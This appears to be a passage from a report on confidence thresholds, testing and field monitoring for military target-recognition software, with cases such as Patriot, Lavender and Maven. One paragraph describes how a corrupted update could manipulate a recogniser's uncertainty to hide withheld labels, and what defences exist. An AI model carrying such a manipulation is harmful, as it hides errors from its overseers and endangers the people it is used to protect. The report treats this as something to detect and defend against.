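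The United States has been trying to shorten that delay. In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, through which a council of senior officers approved the services' requirements. In November 2025 it announced that executives who run portfolios of programmes would have more freedom to trade performance against cost and schedule. A July 2026 memo created a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Another memo is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A manager who can revise a threshold in months can correct one that no longer suits the enemy, but can also relax it to get a late system into service, with fewer outside officers in a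 position to object.

The strongest argument for letting commanders set the threshold is that they answer for the attack and know the mission. But they may not realize that lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the permitted chance of error on a borderline label from 1% to 5%. They are also not neutral between the two kinds of error, because missing a rocket launcher may kill their own soldiers, while labelling a farmer's truck hostile may kill civilians.

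In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, recounts a decision he made in Afghanistan in 2009 with full authority and plenty of evidence. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through high-power scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately took responsibility, and now argues that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. The incident supports his view of responsibility, but it is weaker evidence for human accuracy, since a commander can meet a demanding standard of evidence and still be wrong when every source is mistaken in the same way.

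Lawyers can rule out a threshold, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders. But when 0.98 and 0.99 are both lawful, the law seldom determines which is better. Lawyers have a clearer role when a change turns the system into something they have not reviewed. If they approved a weapon based on tests at one threshold, a much looser threshold calls for a second review.

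### Weapons control orders

Air defence forces have divided this kind of authority for decades. Under a "weapons free" order, crews may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. A senior air defence commander sets the order for an area and a period and can change it by radio, without anyone adjusting the radar or its software.

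These orders change what a crew may do when there is no label, but they do not move the classifier's threshold. The next table applies them to the earlier invented results for 200 hostile vehicles and 800 friendly or neutral ones, assuming that crews treat the system's labels as identification.

| Order | Vehicles the crew may fire at | Hostile | Friendly or neutral | Share that are friendly or neutral |
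|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Those labelled hostile and those with no label | 190 | 74 | 28% |
| Tight | Those labelled hostile | 154 | 10 | 6% |
| Hold | None on the strength of a label | 0 | 0 | n/a |

Withholding a label protects a friendly vehicle when the order is "tight" but puts it at risk when the order is "free". A stricter threshold for the "friendly" label, which an engineer might consider cautious, leaves more friendly vehicles unlabelled and therefore at risk under a "free" order. A unit therefore has to set the threshold and the order together.

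The orders have practical advantages over a numerical dial. There are only three, every crew learns them, and everyone knows who may change them. But they are coarse, and they do not change the criteria inside the software.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 exposed that last weakness. Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down ballistic missiles and aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, the only air defence role of Patriot batteries in the invasion was to protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait mistook a Royal Air Force Tornado for such a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. In April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

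*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Tornado's descent towards its base met the criteria that the Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. Programmers far from the battlefield had based these criteria on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, in effect setting one very broad threshold for all wars. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, to fit the known threat from Iraq.

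The crew followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. All three weapons control orders allow self-defence, so even "hold" would not by itself have ruled out the shot. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so a second check might have saved the aircraft.

Under the criteria, the lack of a reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query also counted as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query. The battery also had little information from other units because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted query system "performed very poorly" throughout the campaign, as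 it had in many exercises. A missing reply was therefore much weaker evidence than the criteria implied.

The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks, and that crews had learned to trust the software. In Iraq, the batteries faced nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties, which the board gives as a ratio of 4,000 friendly to one enemy. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, a false-label rate that would look excellent in a contract. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts fratricides at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft in eleven engagements. With nine real missiles, keeping wrong engagements below 5% of the total would have required a false-label rate below about one in 87,000 sorties. The real calculation is harder because many batteries saw each aircraft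 many times.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but the F/A-18 case suggests that adding people is not enough. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). They probably relied on much the same tracks, so their agreement was little better evidence than a single operator's judgment.

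Strict rules can also fail when people apply them. In 1994 two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Military leaders had believed that their rules of engagement would prevent this, according to *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement*.

### Certainty before an attack

Whoever sets the threshold works within rules about how certain an attacker must be. The rules of engagement card that US ground forces carried in Iraq in 2003 required positive identification before firing. It defined this as "a reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military one, but gave no percentage. A programme that treats a score of 0.95 as reasonable certainty is making its own interpretation, and the commander whose soldiers rely on the system ought to know that.

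Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt (Article 50). They must also presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use if there is doubt (Article 52). Neither article defines how much doubt is enough. If any doubt sufficed, no classifier could support an attack, because no real system reaches a probability of 1.

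States have read the rule differently. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule about people applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after the available information has been assessed, and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. France made a similar declaration about that duty. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and its defence department's law of war manual once stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision reversed this and instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Israel is not a party to the protocol.

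On any of these readings, the rule concerns the commander's doubt after considering everything known about the object. A score of 0.99 is not decisive if a ground unit has just reported a wedding on that road, and a low score may matter little if the truck has been firing rockets. By default, when a system withholds a label from a possible civilian vehicle and no analyst reviews the case, the attacker cannot treat the missing label as permission to attack, so "weapons free" would be the wrong model for ground targets among civilians.

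The rule of doubt protects civilians and civilian objects but not friendly troops, whose protection against fratricide comes from the rules of engagement and whatever limit the force sets for itself. The rule of doubt constrains the cut-off for "hostile" much more than the cut-off for "non-hostile", so a commander has more legal freedom to relax the "non-hostile" cut-off.

### American and British policy in 2026

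Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. A March 2026 primer lists January 2023 as its latest revision (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), requires that weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive sets no minimum confidence for a label and does not name who chooses one. It calls for further testing when a fielded system changes, which raises the question of whether a new threshold counts as a change. A programme can avoid this question by testing every setting that commanders may select.

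The directive is under revision. The White House memorandum, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, and Oliverio was still citing the 2023 text two weeks later. Anyone writing a requirement should therefore check which version applies on the day of signature, and may have to check again each year.

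The haste of the update has drawn criticism. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. A July article in Just Security on the pending update noted that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, argues that the government should treat the chain of software that leads from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The threshold in a labelling model would then come under the same kind of scrutiny as a missile's fuse.

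Congress may fix part of the policy in law, which a future defence secretary could not rewrite as they could a directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement and systems to leave "ultimate human responsibility" with commanders and operators, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Two senators separately proposed rules on reviewing and verifying such systems in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). Neither phrase in the committee's draft gives a number, so a programme would still have to decide what "appropriate" means for its own threshold.

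British policy covers all military uses of AI, not only weapons. In 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence described its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee how the different parts of the ministry apply it, and the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on their work. The ministry's ethical principles, published in 2022, call for clear human responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life. To apply these principles to a threshold, a British programme could name the post that may change it.

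### Lavender and the moving bar

The best-known allegation that an army loosened a threshold in wartime concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that reportedly scored people in Gaza rather than objects in images. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the program rated residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people, but one officer said the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold. Under a broad definition of an operative, the program also marked police and civil defence workers. The officers said they attacked at a lower threshold on days with few targets. Checking a name often took about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

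The army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a random sample and finding it 90% accurate, according to the officers' account in Ynetnews. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. But the 90% figure applies only to the threshold used for that sample. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate would probably have risen above 10%, and the army would have needed a new sample to measure the increase.

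The Israeli army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, in a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The statement does not mention scores or a cut-off.

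Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that the evidence suggested the Israeli tools were meant more for speed than for accuracy, but noted that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The officers' account is specific but anonymous, and the army's denial is broad. A dated record of every change to the cut-off, if one existed, would show investigators which account was right.

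### Approval and control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Mysyshyn doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it, and said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine.

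Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster targeting process makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask whether people can audit a system's decisions and what happens when it fails in a particular environment. The testimony consisted of arguments rather than measurements, but the clinical experiment described earlier supports it, since doctors with the final say still made worse decisions when they saw bad predictions.

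An operator who approves each strike does not control which objects the software leaves unlabelled or how weak the evidence for a "hostile" label can be. The person who set the threshold decided both in advance, for every object. If nobody can name that person, the operator is approving strikes that depend on a choice no identifiable officer made.

### Dividing the authority

Armed forces could divide the decision in several ways.

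| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The programme office fixes one setting | Everyone knows what a label means, and testers have checked it | It may not suit the war that comes, as in the Patriot case |
| The commander may choose any value | The setting can fit the mission | Pressure for targets can push it to a level nobody has tested |
| The software adjusts itself, for example to the length of the queue | It responds within seconds | No officer decides on each change, and an opponent can trigger one |
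| The commander chooses among tested settings above a fixed floor | The setting can fit the mission within known limits | Testing costs more, and staff must understand the choices |

The last arrangement seems the most workable. Someone outside the fight, such as the programme office advised by military lawyers, should set the floor, because the people most tempted to lower it are under fire or under orders to find more targets. Commanders should see the consequences of each setting rather than its score. The invented figures below cover one hour of work by the drone unit described earlier, with 100 hostile and 900 harmless vehicles and a limit of 5% on wrong hostile labels.

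| Setting | Hostile vehicles labelled hostile | Harmless vehicles labelled hostile | Share of hostile labels that are wrong | Objects with no label | Who may select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 1 | 1.6% | 240 | Unit commander |
| Normal | 75 | 3 | 3.8% | 200 | Unit commander |
| Loose | 85 | 9 | 9.6% | 150 | Nobody, unless a higher headquarters changes the floor |

With eight analysts who can each review 25 cases an hour, the strict setting leaves 40 objects unreviewed. A commander preparing a strike might accept that, while one protecting a convoy might prefer the normal setting. The loose setting would suit a unit that has too few analysts and wants to warn its drivers, and it might be harmless if nobody could fire on the basis of its labels. A force could permit it for warnings only, but then every label passed to another unit would have to include the setting that produced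 it.

A floor set as a fixed score would not keep errors within the 5% limit, because the share of "hostile" labels that are wrong rises as hostile vehicles become rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile, about 8% of "hostile" labels would be wrong even at the strict setting. No setting in the table would then meet the limit, and the unit would have to treat "hostile" labels as prompts for an analyst. The floor therefore has to be an error rate for the current mix of vehicles, which someone has to estimate.

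Changing that estimate can change which objects the software labels hostile, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the software combines each image with an assumed share of hostile vehicles, and a staff officer raises that share from one in ten to one in two. The odds for every object rise ninefold, and a vehicle that scored 0.92 now scores just over 0.99 and passes the "hostile" threshold. The intelligence staff should supply the figure, but changing it needs the same authority as changing the threshold.

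A log of changes makes the division of authority over the threshold enforceable. It should record who made each change, when and why, along with the old and new settings, the assumed mix of vehicles and the software version. A crew under attack may not have the minute or two this takes, so they could first enter only a name and a setting, then add the reason by the end of the shift. Commanders may also avoid sensible changes if they expect investigators to read the log. A higher headquarters can reduce this reluctance by reviewing refusals to change a setting as well as changes.

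Relaxed settings should lapse, perhaps after 12 hours, unless the commander renews them. Otherwise a choice made in an emergency can become the normal setting because nobody remembers to reverse it. Nobody can change a missile seeker's setting after launch, so the commander has to choose it beforehand and fire only into areas where the mix of vehicles resembles the one in the tests.

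## Testing the requirement and tracking abstention in the field

A commander who selects a tested setting relies on error rates measured earlier on a range with a limited number of vehicles. The test may have been too small to estimate those rates reliably, and conditions in the theatre may differ from those on the range.

### How many objects a test needs

Suppose a contract limits the selective error to 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors among n independent labels would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n reaches 299. Testers who see no errors in 299 labels can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At a declaration rate of 80%, they need to present about 374 objects, on average, to get 299 labels. Because the number of labels varies from trial to trial, presenting 390 objects gives a 95% chance of getting at least 299.

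A test that allows no errors fails many good systems. Larger tests can allow a few errors and still support the same claim.

| Errors allowed | Labels needed | Objects presented, at 80% declared | Chance of passing if the true error is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true error is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 374 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 592 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 785 | 39% | 97% |
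| 3 | 773 | 967 | 46% | 99% |

A system with half the permitted error rate fails the smallest test almost four times in five, so a supplier needs a system much better than the limit to be likely to pass. The buyer and supplier have to choose a row before the trial. If testers start with the first row and move to the second after seeing one error, they will accept a system with a true error rate of 1% about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

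The required sample size applies separately to each condition the supplier's claim covers. The model requirement lists four: day, night, netting and external loads. Claiming an error rate below 1% in all four takes about 1,500 objects in total. If testers instead spread 299 error-free labels evenly over the four conditions, they can claim only that the error rate in each is below about 4%.

Few test ranges have hundreds of different vehicles. With 18, as in the Lincoln Laboratory collection, testers would have to show each vehicle about 21 times to reach 374 objects. If results from the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.2, its 21 views count as about four independent objects, and the whole trial counts as about 76. The system would label about 60 of those, which supports a claim of a 5% error rate at best. Testers can reduce the correlation by changing a vehicle's position, load and surroundings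 between views, but borrowing more vehicles helps more.

Mistakes in the list of true identities can make a classifier look less accurate than it is. If 1% of the entries are wrong, even a perfect classifier has only a 5% chance of assigning 299 labels without an apparent error. Testers therefore need position logs and vehicle records, because an image analyst's opinion is unlikely to be accurate enough.

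### Scoring the withheld objects

In a trial of 374 objects, the system withholds a label from about 75. These objects do not affect the selective error, so a test team that is short of time may skip confirming what they were. Without that information, the team cannot calculate the declaration rate for launchers or tell whether the system withheld labels from confusers or from tanks.

The team should also record the label the system would have given each withheld object and compare it with the truth. If 70 of the 75 withheld labels would have been right, labelling everything would have produced 5 errors among 374 objects, or 1.3%, and analysts have to review 15 objects to prevent each error. If only 40 would have been right, they review about two. The first result suggests that the threshold is too strict or that the score ranks objects poorly.

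If testers record the system's confidence scores, they can estimate results at other thresholds from the same trial, so offering commanders several settings takes less testing. They still have to confirm the chosen settings on objects that were not in the trial.

### From the range to the theatre

The sample sizes above and the guarantees described earlier assume that later objects resemble the tested ones. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, Dudgeon (1998) judged that software could generally find targets of known appearance against a uniform background, given enough contrast and about 50 to 100 pixels on each target. The software did less well when targets varied or stood among other man-made objects.

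A vehicle's appearance varies because crews turn turrets, open hatches, cover trucks with canvas and attach fuel drums or toolboxes. Crews also park beside buildings, hide vehicles under netting or keep moving while the radar forms its image. Five features that may each be present or absent give 32 versions of one vehicle. Imaging each version at 72 viewing angles takes 2,304 images, without any change in the ground.

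Dudgeon warns that running a recogniser over a large data set may reveal little about situations missing from the data. Even a large number of correct labels on dry grass puts no limit on a system's error rate in snow. Dudgeon's report recommends a standard set of test problems of increasing difficulty. A programme could start with the training conditions, change one factor at a time so that testers can see which change reduced performance, and then combine the changes.

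Training a model on old range vehicles can also lead to errors in war. The US Army's 4th Infantry Division spent a week training models to recognise "hulks", worn-out vehicles used as targets, as tanks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*. A "tank" label then generated a fire mission. In a war, the same model might label a burnt-out wreck beside the road as a tank, although nobody needs to attack it.

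A new mix of vehicles changes the declaration rate even if the classifier performs on each type as it did in the trial. Suppose a system labels 80% of hostile vehicles and 90% of listed harmless ones, and withholds a label from every unfamiliar vehicle. With the model requirement's mix of 100 hostile, 800 listed harmless and 100 unfamiliar vehicles an hour, it labels 800. In a town with 50 hostile, 550 listed harmless and 400 unfamiliar vehicles an hour, it labels 535. The withheld cases rise from 200 to 465 an hour, and eight analysts can clear at most 240.

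### Surges of referrals and silent errors

Changed conditions can make a system withhold many more labels or give confident wrong ones. In the tests described earlier, when the radar's angle changed by a few degrees, Friend's system withheld far more labels, while Turnbaugh's accepted more unfamiliar vehicles at an almost unchanged declaration rate.

When referrals surge, the unit can at least see that something has changed, because the analysts' queue grows, cases expire and more unknowns appear on the map.

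The declaration rate can stay the same when a classifier makes confident errors. In the Lincoln Laboratory test, the classifier kept labelling about 95% of library vehicles while half the labels became wrong. The rate can also stay the same when two changes cancel out. Suppose snow makes the system above label 40 fewer of the listed harmless vehicles but also label 40 unfamiliar vehicles that it used to reject. The rate stays at 80%, but at least 5% of the labels are now wrong.

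How much the error rate grows depends on what changes. It grew enormously when Shaya moved the radar's angle from 15° to 60°, but barely grew in the sleep study, where only the people tested were different.

A change may also be deliberate. Rabanser shows that an attacker can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. For example, a corrupted update might make a recogniser withhold labels only from launchers. If launchers are 2% of the objects, the overall declaration rate falls from 80% to 78.4%, which is easy to miss. Rabanser's proposed defence combines checks on whether confidence scores match the model's real accuracy with cryptographic proof of how the model produced its outputs. The confidence check needs test images of the targeted type, so a unit's reference set should include every type that matters.

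### A monitoring routine

A unit can monitor the declaration rate with control limits, which factories use to mark how far a measurement varies when nothing has changed. If the normal rate is 80% and the system processes 1,000 independent objects an hour, the standard deviation of the hourly rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. Limits set three standard deviations either side of the normal rate are 76.2% and 83.8%, and the hourly rate would fall outside them by chance about once in 370 hours.

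Vehicles arrive in convoys, so the real rate varies more than this formula allows. The trial's hour-to-hour variation gives better limits. An hourly chart will also miss small, lasting changes. Under the formula's assumptions, a daily chart covering 24,000 objects would have limits less than one percentage point either side of 80%, so it would usually show a fall to 78.4% on the first day.

The normal declaration rate depends on operating conditions. *ATR performance modeling concepts* (Ross, Baker and colleagues, 2016) describes models that take these conditions as input and return the probabilities of what a recogniser will report. If such a model predicted a declaration rate of 80% on a clear day and 60% in fog, an observed rate of 80% in fog would be a reason to suspect confident errors. The predictions are only as reliable as the tests behind them, so a new theatre needs wider limits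 around the predicted rate at first.

The unit also needs separate charts for each label and each reason for withholding one. If the system normally applies the launcher label 16 times an hour, a corrupted update that makes it withhold every launcher label would show up within an hour or two.

A chart of declaration rates cannot detect wrong labels that replace right ones in equal numbers, because the rate stays the same. To find these errors, the unit has to audit a random sample of declared objects. Software should choose the sample, because the objects that people happen to follow up are not typical. The auditor should judge each object before seeing the system's label and have better evidence than the classifier had, such as images from a closer pass or data from another sensor.

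At the normal setting described earlier, the system gives 800 labels an hour, of which 78 are "hostile". A simple random sample of 300 labels would contain only about 29 hostile ones, and even if all 29 were right, the error rate among hostile labels could still be almost 10%. The unit could instead draw 60 hostile labels and 300 others each day. That adds 15 cases an hour to the analysts' 200 and leaves them little spare time. The 300 other labels are a small sample for finding missed threats. If 5 of the 722 non-hostile labels each hour are on hostile vehicles, the daily sample will contain about two of these errors, so the unit has to combine several days' results.

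The unit needs to agree in advance on how it will respond to each audit result. Suppose the limit is 5% wrong hostile labels, and the unit withdraws the label when seven or more of the day's 60 audited labels are wrong. A system exactly at the limit would trigger this rule on 3% of days, a system with 10% wrong labels on 39% of days, and one with 20% on 97%. The unit could double the next day's sample after four to six errors, to catch the 10% system sooner.

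| What the unit sees | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration rate falls and more objects look unfamiliar | New vehicle type or variant, or more civilian traffic of unlisted types | Keep the thresholds, add analysts or search less ground, and collect images for the library |
| Declaration rate falls and more objects look ambiguous | Weather or a changed sensor setting | Check the sensor and restore its tested setting |
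| Declaration rate rises above its limit | A software update that raised the scores, or unfamiliar objects passing as known ones | Have analysts confirm hostile labels until an audit is complete |
| Declaration rate is steady but the audit fails | Confident errors in new conditions | Withdraw the affected label in those conditions |

Recalibration means correcting the scores or moving the threshold, using objects of known identity from the theatre. It works when the classifier still gives its correct labels higher scores than its incorrect ones. If unfamiliar buses mislabelled as tanks score higher than real tanks, no threshold can accept the tanks and reject the buses, and the programme has to retrain the classifier or withdraw the tank label.

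A classifier's earlier test results cannot be assumed to hold after it is retrained. In an interview, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that the Maven models US forces used in the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine were poorly adapted to snow and tanks, and that staff had them retrained overnight (Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). A programme cannot collect 374 new objects for every condition in a night, but it can rerun a stored set of test images to check that the update has not made the classifier worse at tasks it already handled. It can then audit far more of the labels during the updated classifier's first days in use.

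Withdrawing a label also takes planning. If analysts must decide every case that the system would have labelled "hostile", their load rises from 200 to 278 cases an hour, more than eight analysts can clear. The unit then has to search less ground or leave some objects as unknown. To restore the label under the 5% limit, the supplier needs at least 59 hostile labels, all correct, in the conditions that caused the failure.

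### Maven's reported accuracy

In 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts. According to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Maven's training data came mainly from deserts, and its success rate dropped in other environments.

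The 60% figure is hard to interpret without a declaration rate. It could describe a system that labels everything and gets 40% wrong, or one that labels 60% of objects, all correctly, and withholds the rest. In the first case, analysts would have to check every label. In the second, they would review only the withheld 40%, and getting 60% of those right would bring the total to 84%, the same as the analysts alone.

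Other accounts show that the success rate depends heavily on location. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less clearly against green jungle than against dusty ground. The review also reports problems with Ukrainian snow and with tanks whose turrets had blown off, but gives no percentage for either. According to Lawfare, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong early in the programme, and special operators disconnected the software. During one raid, however, the software found a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed.

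These percentages probably measure different things, so they do not form a trend. A share of detections that are wrong is divided by the number of detections (report-normalised), while a share of objects identified is usually divided by the number of objects actually present (truth-normalised). The retraining for Ukraine also shows that old figures can go out of date quickly. Manson's more recent account contains no new percentage. Bateman and Manson discuss models that sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers in data from the Pacific, but Manson says that automatic target recognition on board drones has not succeeded, partly because the software is difficult to fit to many types of drone.

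### Civilian harm in Somalia

Shabibi's finding that Maven had not demonstrably made targeting more accurate comes from a study of US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The study uses records from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts in the first three rows below.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
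|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, but a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in four if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

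The rules for strikes changed at about the same time. President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities in March 2017, which gave commanders more freedom to order strikes, according to The War Horse. The designation lifted rules that had required near certainty that no noncombatant would be hurt (The Intercept, 2019). Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each strike. The comparison does not isolate their effects either, because about nine months of the "before" period fell after the designation.

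Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes from the same period that did not would remove most of these problems, but the number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Even with that information, the comparison would need nearly 700 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5. The study therefore does not support claims that Maven reduced civilian harm, but it cannot show that Maven increased it.

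A correct label can also lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim. If the survivor's account is right, the detection would still be correct in an audit of object labels, so audits of strikes have to check who was inside the vehicle.

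Such audits need records that may not exist. A US strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student in February 2024, and the military later accepted that the death was unintentional. When asked about the case, a US military spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI.

Records of strike outcomes have also become scarcer. US Africa Command acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia between January and early December 2026 but stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has cut civilian protection staff and scrapped a records database. If a strike file included the system's label, score, threshold setting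 and software version, an investigator could at least establish later whether a recognition system had contributed to the decision.
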